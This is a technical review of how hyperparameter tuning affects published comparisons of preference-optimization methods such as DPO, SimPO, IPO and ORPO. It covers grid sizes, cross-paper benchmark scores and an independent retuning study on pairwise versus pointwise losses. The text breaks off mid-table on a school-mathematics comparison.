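
| Method | Settings searched besides the learning rate | Runs in a full grid |
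|---|---|---|
| DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 |
| CPO and KTO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 12 each |
| IPO | τ: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 16 |
| ORPO | Weight of the odds term: 0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 | 16 |
| R-DPO | β: 0.01, 0.05, 0.1; length weight α: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 | 48 |
| SimPO | β: 2.0, 2.5; γ: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 | 48 |
| SLiC-HF | Four margins; four weights for the SFT term | 64 |

A full search would give SimPO four times as many runs as DPO. Meng and colleagues say they report the best performance for each baseline, but not whether they ran every combination of settings. They could have fixed β first and then varied the learning rate, for example. They also don't say which data they used to pick the best run. If they used AlpacaEval 2 scores, the reported scores are all slightly too high, because picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to favor lucky runs. The appendix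 gives SimPO's final settings for each model but not DPO's.

### What the extra runs are worth

If all runs of both methods were equally good on average, and their scores varied by chance in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 12 independent runs would score about 1.63 points above the average and the best of 48 about 2.23 points. The longer search would give SimPO a 0.6-point advantage, less than a tenth of its 6.4-point lead over DPO in Mistral-Base.

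The advantage grows in proportion to the spread, so luck could explain the whole lead only if the standard deviation were almost 11 points. The actual spread seems to be much smaller. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points in LC win rate across five random seeds for DPO trained on Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback. With that spread, 48 runs would have an advantage of only 0.4 points over 12 runs.

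Real grids don't meet the assumptions of this calculation. Neighboring settings produce similar models, so 48 runs count as fewer than 48 independent tries. Some settings are better than others, and a longer search is more likely to find them. But the SimPO paper's results give little evidence that the number of runs decided the ranking. SLiC-HF had the largest grid and reached an LC win rate of 10.9 percent in Mistral-Base, compared with DPO's 15.1. R-DPO had as many combinations as SimPO and scored 4.1 points lower.

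### When the range misses the best settings

Searching the wrong range of hyperparameters can lower a method's score far more than searching too briefly. The learning rate alone can matter this much, since doubling it raised SimPO's LC win rate by nine points in version 0.2 of the Llama-3-Instruct setting. Extra runs at the lower rate, however many, probably wouldn't make up that difference.

R-DPO may have had this problem. Its loss adds α times the length difference to the quantity inside σ. When the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, even the smallest α in the grid, 0.05, adds 5, which cuts the pair's starting weight from 0.5 to less than 0.01. With α = 1.0, the pair has practically no effect on training. Many of the pairs with a much longer chosen response therefore had little effect at every setting in the grid. A smaller α might have worked better, so R-DPO's 48 combinations were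 probably less useful than they look.

The main doubt about DPO's tuning is whether the search included small enough values of β. Meng and colleagues found that in Mistral-Base a smaller β could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score, even though it let the model move further from the reference model. They suggested that staying close to a weak reference model may not help. The smallest of the three values tried for DPO was 0.01. If that value worked best, an even smaller one might have worked better.

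SimPO's own search range may also have been too narrow, since its best settings for both Mistral models were at the edges of the grid and better ones may lie beyond it. The best Mistral-Base run used the lowest learning rate, the lower β and the highest γ, so its target margin, γ/β, was the largest the grid allowed. The best Mistral-Instruct run used the higher β and the lowest γ, which gave the smallest margin. Meng and colleagues did go beyond their original range for version 0.2.

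In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues recommend a γ between 0.5 and 1.5 for all setups, but their best values fell outside that range, at 1.6 for Mistral-Base and 0.3 for Mistral-Instruct. Another group that followed the advice could easily end up with a weaker SimPO baseline.

Training for a single epoch probably didn't hurt DPO much in the Mistral-Base setting. Zhou and colleagues saw DPO's performance on Mistral-7B fall sharply after two epochs at β = 0.01, although *RainbowPO* got better results from DPO with three epochs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

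### DPO's score in other papers

If DPO was undertuned in the SimPO paper, other groups should be able to get a higher score with it. Two papers report much higher scores for DPO on Mistral-7B, but only one used data similar to the SimPO paper's and the same benchmark metric. The other, *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), introduced a method called MC-PO.

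| | Meng and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO score on AlpacaEval 2 | 15.1 | 20.6 ± 0.7 | 25.07 ± 6.81 |
| Metric | LC win rate | LC win rate | Plain win rate, ties count half |
| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large |
| Meaning of the ± figure | None given for LC | Standard deviation, 5 seeds | Standard deviation, 3 seeds |
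| DPO's β | Best of three; final value not listed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DPO's learning rate | Best of four; final value not listed | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Chosen from several |

The figure of 25.07 can't be compared with the other two. Nectar is a different dataset, with seven ranked responses per prompt, and both the judge and the metric differ from those in the standard test.

The 20.6 from Zhou and colleagues is a much closer comparison. Their method, WPO, gives more weight to pairs whose responses the current model would be likely to write. They also tested the SimPO model that Meng and colleagues had released for Mistral-Base. Its LC win rate was 21.5 percent, the same as in the SimPO paper, and its raw win rate was 21.4 percent, compared with 20.8 in that paper. The two groups' evaluations agree well, so a more lenient judge can't explain why DPO did 5.5 points better in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

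Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is almost eight times the standard deviation that Zhou and colleagues found between seeds. Their 20.6 is an average over five runs, while 15.1 is the best result of a search and so should, if anything, be a little too high.

Zhou and colleagues used a β of 0.01, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a batch size of 128 and a single epoch, all within the ranges that Meng and colleagues searched in the SimPO paper. They call these Zephyr's official settings, although the Zephyr paper used a β of 0.1 and trained for longer. In a paper, "the Zephyr settings" for DPO may therefore mean a β of either 0.01 or 0.1.

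The most visible difference is the starting model. Zhou and colleagues started from the SFT model released with Zephyr, which scored 38.9 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The SimPO paper's SFT model scored 28.1 percent, so the two were probably different checkpoints, but their LC win rates were close, at 9.5 and 8.4 percent. A model that is only slightly better before preference training could still improve more with DPO, but an effect this large would be surprising. Meng and colleagues may also never have run this combination of settings, or the training code may have differed in some other way.

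Measured against the DPO score from Zhou and colleagues, SimPO's lead shrinks from 6.4 points to 0.9. This may be unfair to SimPO, because the released SimPO model started from the other SFT model and might have done better from the one Zhou and colleagues used. They did not report ordinary SimPO trained from that model, but a version with WPO's weighting added reached 21.9 percent, compared with 24.4 for DPO with the same weighting. They do not list the settings for the SimPO version, so it may have been poorly tuned.

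IPO improved even more than DPO. Zhou and colleagues report an LC win rate of 25.0 percent for it on Mistral-7B, compared with 11.8 in the SimPO paper. IPO trailed DPO in the SimPO paper but beat both DPO and the released SimPO model in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The 13-point gap is hard to attribute to the loss function, since both papers used a loss called IPO. Settings, starting models and implementation details can evidently affect results more than the differences between methods that these tables are meant to measure.

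### Borrowed baselines

Researchers can guard against a weak baseline by using a stronger published score. In *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, Jang (2024) trained DPO and SimPO models but used the SimPO paper's AlpacaEval 2 scores whenever they were higher. Both baseline scores in the Mistral-Base comparison are marked as borrowed. The LC win rates were 15.1 percent for DPO, 21.4 percent for SimPO and 22.0 percent for MIPO.

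This rule prevents a failed baseline training run from making the new method look good. It may even be too strict. If Jang's evaluation gave lower scores than the SimPO paper's, it would have lowered MIPO's score but not the baseline scores borrowed from that paper. Jang does not report the replaced scores, so readers can't tell how large this effect might be.

The rule can't correct a published score that is too low. MIPO leads the borrowed DPO score by 6.9 points, but would lead the one from Zhou and colleagues by only 1.4. The rule also doesn't ensure a comparison with the most relevant method. MIPO compares average log-probabilities and adjusts the influence of the reference model for each pair, so it closely resembles length-normalized DPO. That method reached 21.0 percent in the SimPO paper's Mistral-Base ablation, one point below MIPO.

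The rule doesn't help when no published score exists. Jang also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback's existing responses, a combination missing from the SimPO paper. MIPO scored 34.1 percent there, nine points more than DPO's 25.1. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 26.0 percent before this training, according to the SimPO paper, so Jang's DPO run seems to have made the model slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues searched for good settings for the same model and data, and their DPO reached 28.2 percent. On the pairs that Meng and colleagues had generated, where Jang could use a published score, MIPO led DPO by only 3.3 points.

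Other papers are less clear about where their baselines come from. In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed a loss with neither β nor γ, which leaves only the learning rate and training schedule to tune. It trains the model to raise the geometric mean of the token probabilities (the exponential of the average log-probability) for the chosen response and lower it for the rejected one. They say they thoroughly tuned every baseline and reported the best performance, and they list the same search ranges as the SimPO paper.

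However, their baseline scores match those in the SimPO paper to the decimal in all 48 cases (six baselines, four settings and two AlpacaEval 2 win rates). New training runs would not match this exactly, since DPO varies by 0.7 points between seeds. The table also repeats an apparent mix-up in the SimPO paper, whose main table gives CPO an LC win rate of 10.8 percent in Llama-3-Base, while its more detailed table lists 12.3 for CPO and 10.8 for RRHF, an older method. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues also have 10.8 for CPO. They almost certainly copied the scores, so their paper provides no new evidence about how well DPO can do.

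SimPER's LC win rate in Mistral-Base was 22.4 percent, 0.9 points above SimPO's published score. That lead is too small to matter when different groups ran the evaluations. In Mistral-Instruct the lead was 5.7 points, which is harder to dismiss. SimPER reached these scores with a search over just four learning rates, so it didn't benefit from more runs than its rivals.

### SimPO also needs tuning

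SimPO, like DPO, can suffer from poor settings. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues varied γ across several models and found that SimPO's MT-Bench score was highly sensitive to it. MT-Bench scores barely differ between methods in the standard test, so they are a poor guide to how much a bad γ would lower SimPO's score on AlpacaEval 2. The researchers also had a reason to emphasize the problem, since the main advantage they claim for their own method is that it has no such setting. But the SimPO paper's experiments with γ, described earlier, support their finding.

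The MC-PO experiments show how this can distort a comparison. Chen and colleagues tried a list of seven learning rates for each method and trained every model with three seeds, so each score in their main table took 21 training runs. One learning rate is listed twice, perhaps because of a typo. The lowest was 8 × 10⁻⁷, so they never tried the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that both Zephyr and Zhou and colleagues had used for DPO.

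They did not tune the other settings. They set β to 0.01 for every method that uses it, including SimPO, and set SimPO's γ to 10. A β of 0.01 is reasonable for DPO but far too small for SimPO, because the chosen response's average log-probability would have to be 10/0.01 = 1,000 higher than the rejected one's to reach the target margin. Ahrabian and colleagues have criticized the wider practice of comparing new methods with baselines at default settings.

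No model can reach a margin of that size, so every pair's weight stays at almost exactly 1 throughout training. The loss pushes equally hard on every pair, whether or not the model has already learned it. On Mistral-7B, this version of SimPO scored 18.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with DPO's 25.1, but it beat DPO on Arena-Hard, 48.3 to 42.0. Neither result is much evidence of how SimPO performs with its usual settings.

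DPO was evidently unstable in these experiments. Its standard deviation across three seeds was 6.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 11.9 on Arena-Hard, compared with 0.4 and 0.3 for CPO. A lower learning rate might have helped. MC-PO, which picks rejected responses that the current model still rates highly, scored 30.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, 5.8 points above DPO. The standard error of DPO's average is 6.81/√3, or about 3.9 points, so the lead is only about 1.5 standard errors. With a spread this large, the best of 48 runs would beat the best of 12 by about four points, compared with the 0.4 expected from the stable runs of Zhou and colleagues.

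At least four of the 2026 papers described earlier did not search for DPO's best learning rate. Pang and colleagues downloaded most of their baselines, *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reused the SimPO paper's settings, and *Less Data, Better Alignment* and Qu and colleagues each used a single rate. When papers reuse the SimPO paper's models or settings, their comparisons with DPO depend on the search that Meng and colleagues ran in 2024.

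## Independent studies that retuned every method

The most direct way to find out whether DPO was undertuned is to tune it again alongside its rivals, preferably in a group that invented none of them. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, did this for eight methods. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO were among them, and the other four were new to this kind of comparison:

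- APO-Zero raises the chosen response's probability relative to the reference model and lowers the rejected one's, each through its own logistic term.
- NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment) also raises the chosen response, but pushes down on both responses at half strength so that scores don't grow without limit.
- Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) adds two squared errors to DPO's loss, which pull the chosen response's log-ratio toward 1/(2β) and the rejected one's toward -1/(2β).
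- ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) handles each response as a separate yes-or-no classification, with the chosen one as a "yes" and the rejected one as a "no".

The group modified ORPO and ASFT but invented none of the eight methods, so it had less of a stake in the ranking than most people who publish such tables.

The setup follows the SimPO paper's Base settings closely. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B on UltraChat, then trained each SFT model on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch with a batch size of 128. For each base model, every method started from the same SFT model. They tried at least six values of β for each method, usually with four learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1 × 10⁻⁶.

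A full DPO grid on Mistral has 24 runs, twice as many as in the SimPO paper. Each run took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs, so the grid would need 24 to 48 GPU-days. The whole project used about 651 GPU-days. Few university groups have that much compute, which helps explain why so many papers reuse the SimPO paper's settings.

### The gap on Mistral nearly closes

The table compares length-controlled (LC) win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, for Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback's existing pairs. The middle column comes from the WPO paper by Zhou and colleagues.

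| Method | Meng and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 20.6 | 22.5 to 24.5 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | not given | 22.5 to 24.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 21.5 (the released model) | 23.1 |

The ranges for DPO and ORPO come from the ranking, in which both beat Cal-DPO (22.5 percent) and neither beat IPO, which came first (24.5 percent). After retuning, the four methods in the table are therefore within about two points of one another, compared with almost ten points in the SimPO paper.

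Whatever changed between the two studies raised SimPO's score by only 1.6 points over its published result, but raised the DPO baseline by at least 7.4 points and the IPO baseline by 12.7.

The starting model is an unlikely explanation, because it scored lower before preference training than the one Meng and colleagues used. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that the quantity of SFT data matters little beyond a certain point. With 10 percent of UltraChat, about 20,000 dialogues, each method reached at least 95 percent of its full-data performance. Other features of the SFT stage, such as its learning rate, could still have an effect.

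Decoding differed too. For AlpacaEval 2, they sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.9, whereas the SimPO paper used 0.7 for Mistral-Base. But they generated SimPO's answers the same way, and its score barely changed. Decoding could account for the change only if the higher temperature suited DPO and IPO much better than SimPO.

The longer search gave DPO more chances at a lucky run, but this accounts for almost none of its improvement. With the 0.7-point spread between seeds, the best of 24 runs with equally good settings would beat the best of 12 by only about 0.2 points.

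The IPO results are the strongest reason to doubt the older baselines. Two separate projects with different starting models each got an IPO score more than twice the SimPO paper's.

### DPO's best β was outside the old grid

On Mistral, DPO did best with a β of 0.005 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. On Llama 3.1 8B, its best β was 0.003. Both β values are below 0.01, the smallest in SimPO's grid for DPO. Only the 3B model did best at 0.01.

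A pair's weight falls to one quarter when the difference in log-ratios reaches about 110 at a β of 0.01, 220 at 0.005, and 366 at 0.003. The chat scores peaked at these values of β, so staying close to the reference model evidently did little to improve scores on these benchmarks.

The same pattern is stronger for IPO. Its best β was 0.001 on both Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B, while the smallest value the SimPO paper tried was 0.01 (it calls the setting τ). If both groups' code computes the gap between log-ratios the same way, the target gap is 500 at 0.001 and 50 at 0.01.

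For SimPO, by contrast, the new search on Mistral found the same values that Meng and colleagues had chosen, a β of 2.0 and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The rough conversion by response length described earlier turns 2.0 into about 0.007, close to DPO's retuned 0.005. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO's best β was 1.0, which converts to 0.003, the same as DPO's. The conversion is too crude to prove much, but it suggests that the original grids included a training strength for SimPO that was outside DPO's range.

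β can't explain everything, though, since Zhou and colleagues reached 20.6 percent with settings inside the SimPO paper's search range. If the starting models are comparable, a smaller β adds perhaps two to four points to that, and the other five or so have some different cause.

The new search may also have covered too narrow a range of learning rates. On Mistral, six of the eight methods, including DPO and SimPO, did best at the lowest rate tested, so an even lower one might have helped. On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest. DPO's best rate therefore differed more than threefold between two models of similar size trained on the same pairs, and a group that reused Mistral's settings on Llama would weaken its baseline without noticing.

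The search range for SimPO's margin, γ, may also have been too narrow. Gorbatovski and colleagues list values from 0.05 to 1.0 for γ on Mistral and report that the best run had γ/β = 0.5. With β at 2.0, γ was 1.0. If the listed values are γ itself, the best run was at the upper limit, and the 1.6 recommended in the SimPO paper for this setting was never tried. If they are values of γ/β, the range included γ = 1.6.

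### What one extra setting did for ORPO

ORPO's original loss includes an SFT term and has no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues changed both features and found that each change improved ORPO's performance.

The test of the first change used Llama 3.1 8B, trained on UltraFeedback alone, with the chosen responses as SFT data. The original ORPO, started from the base model, had an LC win rate of 14.8 percent. Running SFT first and then training on ORPO's preference term alone raised the score to 24.1 percent. DPO scored 23.4 percent in the same experiment but did better on Arena-Hard, 17.5 to 15.3.

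The SFT term hurt performance. Starting from the SFT model but keeping the term in the loss gave only 13.4 percent, lower than starting from the base model. This agrees with *RainbowPO*, where the SFT term was the most harmful of seven components. It may also help explain why ORPO scored 14.7 percent in Mistral-Base in the SimPO paper. Meng and colleagues started ORPO from an SFT model, but they kept the SFT loss while tuning the weight of the odds term.

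The second change was to multiply ORPO's log-odds by β, as DPO does with its log-ratios. Standard ORPO is the case β = 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning β raised the LC win rate by 8.3 points for ASFT and by 3.5 points for ORPO, whose score of 28.3 percent was the highest of the eight methods. Without this tuning, ORPO would have scored about 24.8 percent and placed fourth, behind DPO, IPO and SimPO.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

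Gorbatovski and colleagues looked for a feature that separates the good methods from the weaker ones. In their main experiments, they found a consistent difference between losses that compare the two responses and losses that score each one separately. They found no consistent difference between scoring a response by its probability relative to a reference model's and scoring it by its odds.

A pairwise loss, $\phi(r_w - r_l)$, depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and the preference term of ORPO have this form. A pointwise loss, $\psi_+(r_w) + \psi_-(r_l)$, has a separate term for each response, so the chosen response has to score high and the rejected one low in absolute terms.

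Suppose the chosen response has a score of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, with β at 1. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the scores, 1.0, and equals 0.31. ASFT's loss is 0.20 for the chosen response plus 0.97 for the rejected one, or about 1.18. If both scores fall by 1, to 0.5 and -0.5, DPO's loss is still 0.31 because the difference hasn't changed. ASFT's loss falls to 0.95, although the model is no better at telling the two responses apart.

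Cal-DPO doesn't quite fit the definition of a pointwise method, because one of its three terms is DPO's pairwise loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues count it as pointwise, presumably because its other two terms set a target for each response.

The full results on Llama 3.1 8B are below. The last column averages the three best runs in each method's grid, so one lucky run has less effect on the ranking.

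| Method | Type | LC win rate, best run | Arena-Hard | LC win rate, mean of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8 | 19.0 | 26.2 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3 | 20.9 | 25.7 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2 | 17.3 | 22.5 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.1 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2 | 15.2 | 22.8 |
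| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8 | 13.5 | 20.3 |

Every pairwise method beats every pointwise one in all three columns. On average, the pairwise methods score 5.1 points higher on LC win rate and 4.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. On Mistral, every pairwise method also beat every pointwise one on both benchmarks, but the gap on LC win rate was smaller, with Cal-DPO only 0.6 points behind SimPO.

They ran a permutation test to check whether chance could produce such a split. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. The test computes the gap between the group averages for each division and counts how many are at least as large as the gap for the real grouping. If only the real grouping gives a gap that large, the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest possible value. On Llama 3.1 8B, all four measures had this p-value: both AlpacaEval 2 win rates, Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench with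 the open model Kimi K2.5 as judge.

The 3B model gave mixed results. The p-value was again 0.014 for raw win rate and Arena-Hard, but it was 0.057 for LC win rate, where the groups were half a point apart, and 0.44 for MT-Bench. On a summarization task with the same model, the distinction made little difference. Seven of the eight methods won between 90 and 93 percent of comparisons with reference summaries, and ASFT won 87 percent.

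The evidence is a bit weaker than the p-values suggest. The four measures on the 8B model all score the same eight trained models, so they aren't four independent confirmations. Gorbatovski and colleagues also discuss more than one way of classifying the methods, and a p-value of 0.014 is weaker evidence when it comes from the classification that gave the strongest result.

Comparing ORPO with ASFT isolates the effect of the loss type more cleanly, because both methods score responses by length-normalized odds. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO, which uses a pairwise loss, beats ASFT, which uses a pointwise loss, by 7.4 points on both LC win rate and Arena-Hard, a gap that is clear without statistical grouping.

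The finding doesn't help in choosing between DPO and SimPO, since both are pairwise, but it may help explain why some published alternatives perform worse than expected. KTO, for example, also judges responses one at a time, and it trailed DPO on LC win rate in the SimPO paper. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO.

### The explanation from prompt bias

Their explanation starts from the average score that a model gives to the responses to one prompt, which they call prompt-specific bias. Some prompts have a high average and some a low one, for reasons unrelated to which response is better. A loss encourages a change in this average if moving all the scores for a prompt up or down together would reduce it. The size of that incentive is the sum of the loss's derivatives with respect to each score:

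$$G(x) = \sum_{y} \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y)}$$

For a pairwise loss, the derivative for the chosen response is $\phi'(r_w - r_l)$ and the derivative for the rejected response is its negative, so their sum $G(x)$ is always zero. For ASFT at β = 1, the sum is $\sigma(r_w) - 1 + \sigma(r_l)$. With the example's scores of 1.5 and 0.5, this is 0.82 - 1 + 0.62 = 0.44. The sum is positive, so lowering both scores equally reduces the loss. At 0.5 and -0.5 the sum is zero, and lowering both equally no longer reduces the loss.

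Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that a pointwise method therefore uses some of the model's capacity to correct these averages, leaving less for learning to rank difficult pairs. They expect this to make pointwise methods worse only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity for both. On a very hard one, it has too little to correct the averages, so the two kinds of method perform alike.

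A small simulation supports the mechanism. Each prompt was a single number with two answers, and for half the prompts the researchers added the same bonus to both answers. They trained tiny networks with one to eight hidden units and repeated every configuration 1,000 times. All methods ranked the answers equally well without the bonus. When it was added, pairwise methods ranked them better than pointwise methods in networks with three units, but the difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than four. The pointwise methods also removed more of the bias from their scores, as predicted.

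The evidence that this applies to real language models is much weaker. The paper matches the one-unit network to the 3B chat model, the three-unit network to the 8B model and the larger networks to summarization, but it does so after seeing the results. Almost any pattern across model sizes would fit if "intermediate" meant the size at which a gap appeared. A direct measurement on the trained models only partly supported the theory. Pairwise methods retained more prompt bias on the 8B model, but the results for the 3B model were mixed.

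The paper also proves that as β approaches zero, the gradients of IPO, SimPO, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all come to point in the same direction as DPO's. For DPO and IPO, this happens because a tiny β gives nearly every pair the same weight, so both methods simply raise the likelihood of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The result could plausibly explain why well-tuned methods score so similarly. But it also doesn't explain why the three pointwise methods in the theorem scored about four points lower than DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, even at their best β values, which were between 0.0003 and 0.003. For SimPO, the result also depends on ignoring length normalization, because dividing by length changes the gradient's direction whenever the two responses have different lengths.

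### Mathematics without a judge

All the chat results depend on a language model's judgments of the answers. To avoid relying on such judgments, Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They ran SFT on 78,080 worked solutions, trained on 52,864 preference pairs, and tested the models on six sets of problems whose final answers a program can check. These range from GSM8K's school problems to the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the six sets.

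| Method | Type | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | none | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 28.4 | 30.8 |

Preference training of any kind added six to nine points, while the choice among the eight methods made a difference of about two. DPO had the highest average at both sizes, although it led ORPO by only a hundredth of a point at 14B. At 14B, all the pairwise methods scored higher than the pointwise ones. At 7B the groups overlapped, with SimPO, a pairwise method, scoring below the pointwise Cal-DPO and ASFT.

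SimPO's weaker results come largely from one test. With the 14B model, it scored 18.2 percent on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, while DPO scored 23.7 percent. The two methods scored almost the same on MATH500 and AMC23. SimPO may also have needed a wider hyperparameter search, because its best β was 20 for both models, the largest value tried, and its best learning rate was the smallest tried.

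DPO's best β here was 0.1 for the 7B model and 0.05 for the 14B model. Both are at least ten times the values that worked best for chat with the 7B and 8B models. The low values that improve DPO's results on UltraFeedback are therefore no better as universal defaults than the old ones.

In two further tests, the researchers held the score fixed and trained a pairwise and a pointwise version of each. One test used the reward from *AlphaPO*, which becomes SimPO's average log-probability as an extra shape parameter approaches zero. The other used a score known as forward KL, which is based on the ratio of the reference model's probability to the policy's.

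| Score | Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | Qwen2.5-7B, pointwise | Qwen2.5-14B, pairwise | Qwen2.5-14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaPO reward | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version won all four comparisons, narrowly at 7B and more clearly at 14B. This is good evidence that comparing responses directly is better.

These results give little support to the paper's stronger claim that the score plays only a secondary role. At 14B, the pairwise forward-KL method scored 28.4 percent, below all four of the ordinary pointwise methods and 4.4 points below DPO, which is also pairwise. Changing the score lowered performance more than changing the type of loss did in either row. Gorbatovski and colleagues had expected forward KL to do badly, because earlier work had found the same. A fairer conclusion is that the choice of score matters little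 among the popular methods, whose inventors had already chosen reasonable scores.

### Whether any tuned method beats DPO

In a summary for ICML 2026, *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* calls for controlled comparisons instead of broad claims that one method is best. Its results don't support the stronger conclusion that no tuned rival outperforms DPO.

On Llama 3.1 8B, DPO is last among the four pairwise methods on both benchmarks. ORPO and IPO each lead it by 1.4 points on LC win rate, and SimPO leads it by 0.8. These leads are small relative to the error of about 0.8 points on each score, and ORPO's lead depends on one exceptional run. When the best three runs are averaged, ORPO falls behind DPO, while IPO and SimPO stay just under a point ahead. On the 3B chat model, DPO has the highest LC win rate at 11.4 percent, compared with 10.6 to 11.2 for the other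 three.

IPO has the highest LC win rate on Mistral, 1.5 points above SimPO. This lead is much larger than the errors listed for the two scores, but those errors, 0.1 points or less, are too small to represent the full uncertainty from the choice of prompts. The raw win rates on the same 805 prompts have errors of 1.3 points, and IPO's LC error on Llama 3.1 8B is 0.8 points. SimPO's raw win rate is also 1.5 points higher than IPO's, so the two are best regarded as tied on AlpacaEval 2.

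SimPO's results on Arena-Hard are harder to dismiss. It came first on Mistral with 22.3 percent, and its confidence interval does not overlap with that of IPO, which scored 15.9 percent. The ranking shows only that DPO scored between 12.7 and 22.3 percent, so SimPO's lead over it could be large or negligible. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO was again first, 2.5 points ahead of DPO, a little under two standard errors.

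Arena-Hard is arguably the cleaner test here. Each method's LC score is the highest from its grid, so it partly reflects luck on those prompts, whereas Arena-Hard tests the selected model on different ones. But Arena-Hard has no length correction, so a wordier SimPO model would benefit.

SimPO did this on Llama 3.1 8B with the smallest search of any method. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried seven values of β but fixed γ/β at 0.5 and the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷, because the SimPO paper had covered the same data and model size. On this model, a full DPO grid had 18 runs and NCA's had 36. A wider search could well have found a higher score for SimPO, so the comparison is, if anything, biased in DPO's favor.

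### Peak scores and typical scores

The best run in a grid search shows how well a method can perform after a search for the right settings. A group with time for only three or four runs needs to know how the method performs at the other settings in the grid.

In the Phi-3 experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, DPO nearly matched the length-normalized methods with its best hyperparameters, but its performance dropped much more than theirs with other settings. If that holds on UltraFeedback, it would explain why DPO trails in most published tables, where the authors tuned it lightly, but catches up when someone tunes it thoroughly.

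Gorbatovski and colleagues came to a different conclusion about stability. They plotted each run's LC win rate against its learning rate divided by β, a rough measure of how hard training pushes the policy. Methods with a reference model, including DPO, were generally less likely to deteriorate at unfavorable settings than those without one, including SimPO. Both groups had about the same peak LC win rates.

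The two studies used different models, data and ways of scoring answers, so each could be right about its own case. How fragile a method looks also depends on the range of settings tested. It looks more fragile when the grid includes many settings that its users would never choose than when the grid stays close to the optimum. On the Llama models, Gorbatovski and colleagues tested SimPO with β from 0.05 to 5, and nobody following the SimPO paper's advice would use the lower end of that range.

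Their averages of each method's best three runs suggest little difference between DPO and SimPO near the peak. On Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation across those runs was 0.7 points for both DPO and SimPO and 2.3 for ORPO. On the 3B model, it was 0.2 for DPO and 0.4 for SimPO. The other two of ORPO's best three runs on the 8B model averaged about 24.4 percent, almost four points below its winning score, so a group with a small budget would probably have concluded that ORPO was worse than DPO.

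## Trials on other tasks, model sizes and random seeds

Retuning brings DPO close to SimPO on Mistral, but most of the evidence for this comes from chat benchmarks. Other researchers have compared many of the same losses on problems whose answers a program can check, with smaller and larger models, and with several random seeds per method. Their results help show how far a ranking from the standard test holds in other settings, though they can't determine which method is ahead on AlpacaEval 2.

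### Twenty losses on school mathematics

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with DPO and 19 variants of it, five times each with different seeds. The preference pairs came from a model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and Li scored the trained models on the 1,319 test problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DPO and seven of the variants.

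| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation, 5 seeds | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2 | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
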